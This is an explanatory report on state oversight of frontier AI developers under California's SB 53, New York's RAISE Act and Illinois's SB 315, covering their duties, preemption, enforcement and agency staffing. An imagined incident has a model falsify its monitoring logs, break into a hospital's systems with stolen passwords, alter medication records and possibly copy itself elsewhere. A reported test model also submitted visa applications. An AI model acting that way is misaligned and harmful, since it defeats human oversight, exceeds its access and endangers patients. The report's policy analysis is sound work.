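# Can US state governments oversee frontier AI developers?

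## What would a state need in order to oversee a frontier AI developer?

A few companies build the most capable AI systems and sell access to them around the world. The United States has no general federal law for supervising those companies, but three states have passed their own laws: California (SB 53, in force since January 2026), New York (the RAISE Act, in force from January 2027) and Illinois (SB 315, enacted in 2026). Whether a state can use its law to supervise a developer depends on practical matters such as who works at the agency, what the company has to tell them, where its servers are, and whether a court or Congress might invalidate the law.

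### Frontier models and the companies that build them

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, starts from the "foundation model", a general-purpose model that takes a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at a given time, so the group keeps changing. The report's examples, from March 2025, were models from five American and three Chinese companies, and newer models have since overtaken all of those models.

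A statute needs a more precise definition. SB 53, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, bases its definition on computing power. A frontier model is a foundation model trained using a total of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. Ten thousand modern AI chips, each performing roughly 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total if they ran continuously. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or has started to. A *large* frontier developer also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

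Computing power is an imperfect proxy for capability. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) cites outside estimates that only a few models, including some from OpenAI and xAI, had crossed the computing threshold by October 2025. It adds that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below the threshold, even though US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than comparable American models.

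The closest thing to a list of leading US developers in late 2026 is the set of companies that signed a voluntary White House safety accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, though coverage of the signing in September lists xAI instead of SpaceX. The list is political, and signing the accord is not evidence that a company has crossed the 10^26 threshold.

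There are few frontier AI developers, mainly because it costs so much to assemble tens of thousands of chips, the data to feed them and the engineers to run them. An agency can get to know six companies far better than six thousand, but each of the six has much more money and expertise than the agency does.

### The work of supervision

Before anything goes wrong, officials have to learn what a company is training, what it expects the model to be able to do, and where the model will run, including inside the company, where an unreleased model may already be writing code. The developer holds nearly all of this information. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the models can do or whether companies keep their own safety commitments.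 These groups want stricter laws and have reason to put the point strongly, but Bommasani and colleagues, who took no position on any bill, also found "systemic opacity in key areas".

Someone then has to judge whether the company's safety claims hold. Suppose a developer reports that its model cannot help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. To check this, a state needs either test results detailed enough to reveal weak points, or access to the model, along with people who can run their own tests. Bommasani and colleagues, who call their general approach "trust but verify", concede that AI evaluation is not yet a rigorous science. A state therefore needs people who can argue with the developer about whether a test measured the right thing, not just follow a checklist as an elevator inspector would.

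Precautions sometimes fail, and the state has to find out when they do. It may hear from the company, an employee or a victim. In October 2026, a federal task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behavior by their products (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). A State Department spokesman said the order was prompted by an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. A company probably would not have to report such an episode to California, because a critical safety incident under SB 53 generally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm. The one exception is when a model deceives its own developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

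Noticing a problem is of little use unless the state can make the developer fix, restrict or turn off the model. Fining the developer for a breach afterwards does not stop a model that is already running. State legislators have mostly not addressed the power to compel such changes. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build in a means of full shutdown. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, found no such requirement in the newer bills from California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

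Oversight capacity, meaning a state's ability to do all this in practice, has four parts:

- Staff and skill. Judging a safety claim takes people who understand the tests, and an incident report needs a reader who can tell a serious one from a trivial one.
- Information. The state has to receive facts that only the developer holds, early enough to use them and in a form that it can check.
- Legal reach. An order or a penalty has to bind a company whose engineers, servers and customers may be in other states or abroad.
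- Secure legal authority. The state's powers have to survive a lawsuit and a change of mind in Congress.

A state will find it hard to make up for a shortage of expertise, access to information or secure legal authority with more of the others. Excellent engineers with no right to see test results can do little more than read what the company publishes, and an agency that receives every test result but employs nobody who can interpret them is not much better off. Insecure authority weakens oversight more indirectly, by giving a company that expects a law to be invalidated a reason to litigate rather than comply, and a legislature a reason not to fund a permanent office.

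### How a state acts, and when federal law displaces it

A state government broadly resembles the federal one. A legislature passes statutes and the budget, and a governor signs or vetoes them. Agencies carry out the statutes, with only the powers the legislature has granted and the staff the budget covers. The attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, investigates companies and sues to enforce state law. Under SB 53, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which otherwise deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the incident reports, but only the attorney general can sue for penalties. If Cal OES learns of a violation from a report, it therefore has to persuade the attorney general to act.

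States do not need special permission to regulate AI. They hold the police power, which is the general power to govern, including to protect public health, safety and welfare. The federal government has no such general power and can act only under the powers that the Constitution lists. But when it acts validly, federal law displaces state law, which is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, traces this to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" even when state law conflicts with it.

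Express preemption, the simpler kind, occurs when Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. Any dispute is then about how much the wording covers. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a House draft from June 2026 would have preempted state AI laws for three years. A Senate draft would also have overridden them, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

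Implied preemption needs no such words. Courts infer it in either of two situations:

- Federal regulation of a field is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves states no room. The Supreme Court has treated nuclear safety this way.
- State and federal law conflict. A company may be unable to obey both, or the state law may obstruct what Congress was trying to achieve.

If a federal statute required developers to keep a certain kind of security breach secret and a state law required them to publish it, nobody could comply with both, and the conflicting state law would give way. If Congress created a federal license for frontier models and meant it to be the only approval needed before release, developers could still comply with a state that demanded a second license, but a court could well find that the state's demand obstructed the federal plan.

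Whether federal law preempts a state law depends on what Congress intended, which makes outcomes hard to predict. Courts sometimes presume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health and safety. That should help a state defending an AI safety law, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and that since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies to federal laws that expressly preempt state law. Even when a federal law has an express preemption clause, a court can find that the law implicitly preempts more than the clause covers.

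There is currently little federal AI law for a state statute to conflict with, which is also why oversight fell to the states. Congress has debated a good deal but has enacted no general law on frontier AI. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, three serious frontier AI bills were pending. All three would let the federal government block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

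The executive branch has been more active, mostly through voluntary agreements. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the September accord as a continuation of self-regulation. CSIS records one exception, a June 2026 export control order that barred non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, but such an order is far from routine supervision. When Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, he defended California's role by citing "the absence of a comprehensive federal framework" (quoted in Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*). California also had an advantage that most states lack, since many of the companies have their headquarters there. Singer and Phillips-Robins name California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind frontier developers.

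### An imagined incident, day by day

Suppose a large frontier developer in San Francisco uses an unreleased model internally to write and run software. On Monday morning, its engineers discover that over the weekend the model falsified the logs they use to monitor it and used stolen passwords to enter the computer systems of a private hospital group in Fresno, where it has been changing medication records. The engineers cut off the model's access, but they cannot rule out that a second copy is running elsewhere.

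On Monday, the official in Sacramento first has to learn of the incident. Because patients could die, SB 53 gives the company 24 hours to tell an authority "appropriate based on the nature of that incident", which could be Cal OES, the FBI or the Fresno police. The ordinary deadline for a report to Cal OES is 15 days. If the company does call Cal OES, the official has to find out which model is involved, what it can still reach, and whether its weights have been copied outside the company (the weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run it). That requires someone on duty who knows to ask. The official also has to be allowed to share the information. SB 53 lets Cal OES send incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it doesn't list private hospital groups. A careful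 official would therefore want a lawyer's advice before forwarding the report to the people in most danger, though a bare warning may not require it.

On Tuesday, the company announces that it has contained the model, and the official has to decide whether to believe it. The best evidence would be the monitoring logs, but the model is known to have falsified them. It would also help to review the company's promises about internal use in its published safety framework and its latest summary to Cal OES of the risks from that use. If Cal OES has nobody who can analyze this evidence, it could ask the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models under voluntary agreements with several developers and might have tested this one. Getting legal authority to investigate is harder. SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the report but does not empower it to demand the logs, question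 the engineers or test the model. If the company learns more, it "may" file an amended report. To require more, the state would need authority from another law.

On Wednesday, network traffic points to a second copy of the model, running on rented servers in Virginia. The official wants those servers shut down, and wants the company to stop using the model internally until it has found the fault. To pursue this, the state needs to know who owns the servers and what else depends on them. It also needs lawyers who can draft an emergency application overnight and an expert who can explain the danger to a judge. SB 53 offers little help. Its penalties are capped at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the smallest revenue that makes a developer "large", and the attorney general would first have to prove a violation, such as the company's failure to follow its own framework. A shutdown order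 would have to rest on other state law, and it is unclear how far a California judge's order would bind a server company in Virginia.

Federal law could still limit California's oversight. If a federal agency with the legal authority had told the company to leave the second copy running while investigators traced it, the company could not obey both governments, and the federal order would override California's. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. And if the company had called only the FBI on Monday, Cal OES might not have heard from it yet, since the 15-day deadline is still almost two weeks away.

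## What do the California, New York and Illinois laws require?

SB 53 gives California few emergency powers partly because Governor Newsom had vetoed a bill with more of them, SB 1047, in 2024. State senator Scott Wiener introduced both bills. SB 53 became law a year after the veto and was much narrower, and legislators in New York and Illinois then adopted most of its wording.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

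SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. An outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and a new state Board of Frontier Models would have written auditing standards and updated the law's scope by regulation. A developer could have owed up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model if the model killed or injured people, damaged property or put public safety at imminent risk, and up to 30% for a repeat offense, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers. For a $100 million model, those penalties would be up to $10 million and $30 million. The attorney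 general could also have asked a court for an injunction, an order to do or stop doing something, which is what the official in the hospital example needed on Wednesday.

Newsom's veto message objected mainly to how the bill decided which models to cover. Because the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, he thought it could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill held large models to strict standards even when people used them for basic functions. But he accepted that the state had a role, and wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

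He then commissioned a working group under Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley. The group published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, explains the reasoning behind the report's "trust but verify" approach. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies then verify their claims. The approach is also a response to uncertainty. Lawmakers may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait, but mandatory disclosure at least produces evidence for better rules later.

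The working group used the tobacco industry, which concealed what it knew about smoking and lung cancer, as a cautionary example. The group recommended incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation of AI companies' safety practices, as well as disclosure by the companies.

Lawmakers kept most of SB 53's disclosure requirements but dropped much of the verification. An earlier version required yearly outside audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained in its *SB 53* analysis that the delay would give a young auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed the audit requirement in September 2025. As the bill progressed, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million, and removed the attorney general's power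 to change by regulation which developers the law covers. The committee later called the result "very light-touch".

### The three laws side by side

The Future of Privacy Forum noted that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois soon used it as one. All three laws now use the same computing and revenue thresholds and nearly identical definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. A business that only uses, hosts or builds on someone else's model is not a frontier developer, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains for New York. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot therefore has no duties under these laws.

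The main terms come from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is the formal name of SB 315:

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
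| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same thresholds as California |
| What the company publishes | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
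| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | Office within DFS | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who may make rules | Cal OES, only to accept equivalent federal reporting rules | Office within DFS | No general rulemaking power |
| Registration and fees | None | Filing every two years; a share of the state's costs | Yearly filing; a share of the state's costs |
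| Outside audit | None | None | Yearly |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation |
| Who sues for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

### What a developer does under SB 53

The central requirement is that a large developer write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. The framework covers ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around the company's controls. SB 53 sets no minimum standard for any of them. A company could write that it will add safeguards once a model gives a trained biologist substantial help with a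 pathogen, or it could choose a much lower threshold. Either would satisfy the law as long as the company explained its approach.

Once a company publishes its framework, though, it is legally required to follow it. The company may still change the framework, which it must review every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. SB 53 gives the state no power to reject a change that weakens the framework.

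A developer must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller frontier developers, the report is mostly basic product information, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The "system cards" that leading companies already publish with new models satisfy this requirement if they contain this information.

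Transparency reports don't cover models that a company uses internally but has not released. For those, a large developer must send Cal OES a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. New York's rule is slightly stricter because the DFS office must agree to a different schedule.

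A developer must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The report can be brief, because Cal OES's form covers only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reads the law as requiring this report even if the developer warns the police within 24 hours about an imminent danger. Members of the public can also file reports, but Cal OES only has to review those from developers.

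Employees are another possible source of information. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company if they reasonably believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if it has broken no law. If an employee shows in court that the disclosure contributed to being fired, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it to make a report. The late amendments removed protection for contractors, who do some of the industry's safety testing.

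SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large developers. A startup with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report a critical safety incident, but it faces no civil penalty under SB 53 if it fails to do so. A large developer's penalty depends on the severity of the violation and is capped at $1 million per violation. SB 53 does not define how to count violations, so a court might treat a six-month framework breach as one violation or as many.

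### New York after the March 2026 amendments

The RAISE Act started out stricter than SB 53. The version that the New York legislature passed in 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat offenses. It also defined incidents more broadly. According to the National Law Review, they included the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorized use of a model, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Under the amended law, the theft of weights counts as an incident only if it results in death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. A company that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model would therefore probably not have to report the theft to New York unless such harm followed.

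Governor Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, replacing the original text entirely. Besides lowering the penalties and narrowing the definition, they dropped the section that protected employees from retaliation, so New York workers must rely on other laws. The amendments also moved the safety reports from the attorney general to a new office inside DFS, the state's financial regulator, to align the law with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Under the original act, the attorney general could have read a developer's unredacted safety protocol. A developer may now redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. It must keep the full version for five years, but the publication rules don't require it to show that version to anyone.

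New York kept two provisions that California lacks. The first is a faster deadline for reporting incidents. The 72 hours start when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay the deadline by leaving its investigation unfinished. If this law had covered the hospital break-in, and the engineers had recognized what they had found on Monday morning, a report to New York would have been due by Thursday morning.

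The other is a regulator with some powers and funding of its own. The amendments give the DFS office rulemaking authority (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it can fill in details without returning to the legislature. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file, and large developers together pay the program's running costs. Whether DFS can get enough expertise with that money depends on whom it can hire.

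The items the act lists for the disclosure statement are administrative: the company's names and addresses, its major owners and three contact people. But the act also requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". DFS might try to use that phrase, or its rulemaking authority, to ask for safety information, and a developer might reply that the legislature meant only the listed items. The dispute would matter because, as with a license, a company cannot lawfully operate its model in the state without a current statement.

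### What Illinois adds

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, with sponsors from both parties, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Most of the law combines provisions from the other two. It takes the whistleblower section from California's law and adds the state's emergency management agency to the places where an employee may report concerns. The 72-hour deadline, the penalties, and the registration and fees come from New York's. A developer that fails to register or files false information faces a further penalty of $1,000 a day, which the agency can impose itself after a hearing.

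Wilson Sonsini calls the yearly audit the first such requirement in the United States. A large developer must hire a third party to check its compliance with the law's framework and transparency requirements, from January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must provide all the material the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

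The audit report covers whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how good its internal controls are, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real authority. This should make it harder for a company to publish a framework and then ignore it. Cooley (2026) describes a broader shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to demonstrate that their processes work.

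Under SB 315, the auditor must check compliance, which largely means checking that the company followed its own framework. If the framework includes one weak test for dangerous biological knowledge, and the company ran that test and reported the result honestly, the auditor could find full compliance. The auditor may recommend better procedures for staying in compliance, but SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough or to test the model.

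The state also sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. They can ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". The developer keeps the unredacted version while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) emphasizes the rules on auditors' expertise and conflicts of interest. Those rules help, but the developer still picks and pays its auditor, and an auditor who wants to be hired again next year has some reason to be lenient.

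Illinois would also let federal rules replace more of its requirements than the other two states would. California and New York may let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting rules by following equivalent federal ones. In Illinois, a developer could satisfy the whole act that way, but only under a federal regime that also requires independent audits, which Congress has not enacted.

### Who does what, and what no state can do

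Under all three laws, the company makes nearly all the technical decisions. It decides which capabilities count as dangerous, which tests to run, what safeguards are enough and whether to release the model. It is also the first to judge whether an event is a critical safety incident, so a state will usually not hear about a borderline case that the company resolves in its own favor. In Illinois, the company will also choose the auditor.

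The states' own work is mostly clerical and legal. They set up reporting channels, protect the information they receive, review developers' incident reports, share them with other parts of government when that seems wise, and publish a yearly report with anonymized totals. Their attorneys general can sue developers. New York and Illinois will also keep a register and collect fees. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether the legislature should change the law's definitions. This is a weak substitute for the power to change them, but it may help if computing power becomes a worse guide to capability.

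None of the three statutes sets a minimum safety standard or creates a process for a state to approve a model before its release, as an aviation regulator certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers. In the hospital example, Cal OES lacked express power to test a model or have it shut down, and the New York and Illinois acts don't grant those express powers either. DFS could try to add to its powers by rule, but it would struggle to derive a power to block releases from a law about disclosure.

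None of the three laws gives people harmed by a model a new right to sue. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations, and in California only the attorney general can recover the civil penalty. Victims would have to sue under ordinary law, which all three leave in place.

### Too weak or too burdensome?

Advocates of stricter laws point out that companies write their own rules. Current and former OpenAI employees warned in a 2024 open letter that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to share what they know about risks, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of SB 1047. The new laws create obligations, but they also give companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises a specific test before every release risks a penalty whenever it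 skips the test, but it risks very little if it promises only "appropriate evaluation." The maximum penalty is also small enough that a company racing a competitor to release a model could treat it as a cost of doing business, although a public lawsuit over safety might hurt the company more than the fine.

Anthropic supported SB 53 based on a different view of competition. It told the legislature that it and other leading companies already followed most of these practices, but that without a law, competition would put growing pressure on them to cut back on safety work and disclosure. A company that already complies has an obvious interest in a law that binds its rivals, and critics can fairly reply that a law which mostly requires what companies already do will not make anyone much safer today. Still, preventing such cutbacks has some value, and voluntary commitments cannot do it reliably.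 AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favors free markets, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Ziosi and colleagues also treat SB 53 as a first step, and want California to strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

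The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed SB 53 unless lawmakers amended it. They called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They said a company may not know all the facts 15 days after discovering an incident. They considered quarterly summaries of internal risk unnecessary, and said the summaries could be valuable to hackers if Cal OES failed to protect them. They also saw no reason to write special whistleblower rules for one industry.

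The groups are right that a late or incomplete document can violate SB 53, which contains no grace period. But the penalty has to reflect severity, and an attorney general seems unlikely to use lawyers' limited time on a missing web link. The deadline is easier to defend, since the first report needs only a short statement and the company can amend it later. New York and Illinois evidently thought 72 hours was feasible. None of the groups' objections included an estimate of what compliance would cost a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

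The same groups also argued that SB 53 covers too few companies, because a small developer can build a dangerous model. The working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, citing DeepSeek as an example. The legislature conceded part of the point in SB 53, finding that smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risks in the future and that further legislation may then be needed. But the argument for wider coverage is hard to reconcile with the complaint about burden, since extending all the law's duties to small companies would impose the heaviest costs on those least able to pay them.

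Developers may also dislike answering to several states at once. For now, the laws are similar enough that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a de facto national standard. For instance, a company that reports every incident within 72 hours will meet all three states' ordinary deadlines.

### The enforcement record

There appears to be no public report of a lawsuit under SB 53 as of early December 2026, eleven months after the law took effect. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

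The absence of lawsuits is weak evidence about how well companies are complying. They may be following the law, the attorney general may be investigating privately or settling problems with a phone call, or nobody in the state government may have noticed a violation. The first official figures on incidents should come from Cal OES, which has to report anonymized totals every year beginning in January 2027. The attorney general has to do the same for whistleblower reports. A total of zero incidents would be ambiguous, because the definition of an incident is so narrow that a year of serious near misses could produce no reports.

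## Do state agencies have enough skilled people?

Very few people carry out SB 53. Governor Newsom's 2026–27 budget proposed two positions for the law at Cal OES, at $618,000 a year. It also proposed eight at the state Department of Justice, which the attorney general runs, at $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), for a hearing in March, lists both requests.

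### California's ten positions

The same budget gave Cal OES 1,914 positions and the Department of Justice 6,093, so SB 53 accounts for about one position in 960 at Cal OES and one in 760 at the Department of Justice. Cal OES also requested three positions to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations, one more than it requested for frontier AI. The comparison is a little unfair, since California has 58 counties and more than 480 cities to advise about pets, and only a handful of frontier developers. But it suggests that the state sizes a new program more by the tasks in the statute than by how much harm a failure could do. For SB 53, Cal OES listed two tasks, which were setting up a channel for incident reports and another for confidential summaries of risk from internal use. The request does not mention analyzing either, although SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers'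 incident reports.

Legislators also passed SB 53 without an estimate of what it would cost Cal OES, because late amendments came after the cost analysis. Committee staff compared agencies' other funding requests with the estimates made while those bills were moving through the legislature, and most roughly matched.

It is less clear what the enacted budget provided for SB 53. The subcommittee postponed its decision in March. The California Senate's *Budget Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from late June, gives five examples of Senate bills that received funding, and SB 53 is not among them. The omission is only weak evidence that SB 53 went unfunded, because a summary of a $351.7 billion budget leaves out most items of this size. The proposed figures are the best guide to the scale of the effort, though lawmakers may have changed them.

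At least one person from the small field of frontier AI policy has moved to Cal OES. Michael Chen worked on the guide to SB 53 by Ziosi and colleagues while at the University of Oxford, and the guide's author notes list Chen as now at Cal OES, without giving a role.

Other state employees could help. Cal OES oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and the Department of Justice has a cybercrime section and a consumer protection section. The department can grow quickly when an attorney general wants it to. It spent $20.4 million in 2024–25 on litigation against the federal government and projected that it would need $34 million the following year, about 15 times its request for SB 53. So it would probably assign lawyers beyond the eight positions to a serious case. Finding more people who understand AI evaluations would be harder, because lawyers can move between subjects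 more easily than a cybersecurity analyst can learn to judge a test for dangerous biological knowledge.

### What a position costs

Dividing each request by its number of positions gives a rough cost per position. The table's last row comes from the California Department of Finance's *Amendment to and Addition of Various Budget Bill Items* (2026) and is about a website where Californians can ask data brokers to delete their personal information.

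| Program | Positions | First-year request | Cost per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, Cal OES | 2 | $618,000 | $309,000 |
| SB 53, Department of Justice | 8 | $2.2 million | $275,000 |
| Pet evacuation planning, Cal OES | 3 | $668,000 | $223,000 |
| AI Transparency Act (labeling of AI-generated content), Department of Justice | 4 | $1.2 million | $300,000 |
| Illegal online gambling, Department of Justice | 3 | $1.1 million | $367,000 |
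| Data broker deletion website, California Privacy Protection Agency | 2 | $2.2 million | $1.1 million |

These numbers include more than salaries. A request typically also has to cover health insurance, pensions, office costs and software, and it may include contractors. The two data broker positions look very expensive because the same request covers outside developers and the cost of checking consumers' identities. The gambling request includes financial and software consultants and expert witnesses.

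The cost per position is weak evidence of the staff's skill. Cal OES could be spending the $309,000 per position on two well-paid specialists, or on two administrators and a contractor to build a secure website. The second seems at least as likely, because the request was for setting up two reporting channels.

### Does an agency that receives reports need many people?

Cal OES may need only a few people, because SB 53 requires so little of it. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, praises SB 53 for relying on disclosure and incident reports rather than rigid technical requirements or approvals before release. Such a law needs fewer officials than a licensing system would.

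The small volume of paperwork supports this view. If six companies count as large frontier developers and each sends a summary of internal risks every three months, Cal OES receives 24 summaries a year, or one a month for each of the two employees doing this work. Developers will probably send few incident reports, because SB 53 defines incidents narrowly. Two people can log all this, store it securely and write the yearly report.

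Evaluating the reports is much more work than filing them. Suppose a summary states that a company tested whether its newest internal model could evade monitoring, and concluded that the risk was low. An administrator can file it in a few minutes, but a specialist might spend two weeks working out whether the test was hard enough, and would then want to question the company. SB 53 doesn't require Cal OES to evaluate the summaries, but without that evaluation the state has only the company's own judgment of the risk.

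*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that SB 53 provides "no systematic way to verify compliance" and leaves enforcement to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. More staff would solve part of this problem under the current law. An analyst could list every test that a company's published framework promises, check the list against the public report for each new model, and pass any gaps to the attorney general. Assigning one full-time analyst to each developer would take about six people. They would need enough skill to recognize a weaker test, since a company can describe it in much the same words as the one it promised.

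Emergencies put a different strain on a small team. Keeping one specialist on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, not counting vacation and sick leave. Cal OES runs a warning center that answers calls around the clock, so a developer could report the hospital break-in at 3 a.m., but the person who answered might not know to ask whether a second copy of the model was running. Two specialists could take turns being on call, which would be much better than nothing, but they would struggle to keep it up through an incident that lasted weeks.

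In the gambling request, the Department of Justice expected two lawyers and a legal secretary to handle one or two cases at a time, with each case taking about three years. At that rate, eight positions could handle roughly three to five cases at once if they did nothing else. That may be enough for an industry with about six large companies, although an AI developer would probably hire more lawyers than an illegal casino. The delay is a bigger problem because frontier developers now release new models every few months, so a judgment after three years would concern a model the company had long since replaced.

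Cal OES has a mixed record of managing technical suppliers. In 2018–19, it began seeking money for a digital 911 system that it expected to finish by 2022, at a five-year cost of $132 million. It has spent $456.6 million since 2019, most of it on monthly operating charges, and now expects to finish in 2030. It paused the project in late 2024 after dispatch centers reported lost and misrouted calls. Committee staff wrote that earlier updates to the legislature had left out or understated significant problems. A telephone network is very different from a set of AI safety reports, but overseeing either requires officials who can tell when a company's technical account is too optimistic. Although the pandemic caused some of the delay, the 911 project gives some reason to doubt that Cal OES has enough of these officials.

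### New York and Illinois

New York gave the RAISE Act to an agency with more relevant experience, the Department of Financial Services (DFS). Davis Wright Tremaine notes that DFS has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade. Its staff are used to asking banks and insurers for technical evidence and penalizing them when the evidence is poor. This experience should help them assess some parts of a frontier AI framework, such as how a company protects its model weights from theft. It will help less with judging whether a model can assist in making a pathogen, because most bank examiners have never had to consider that question.

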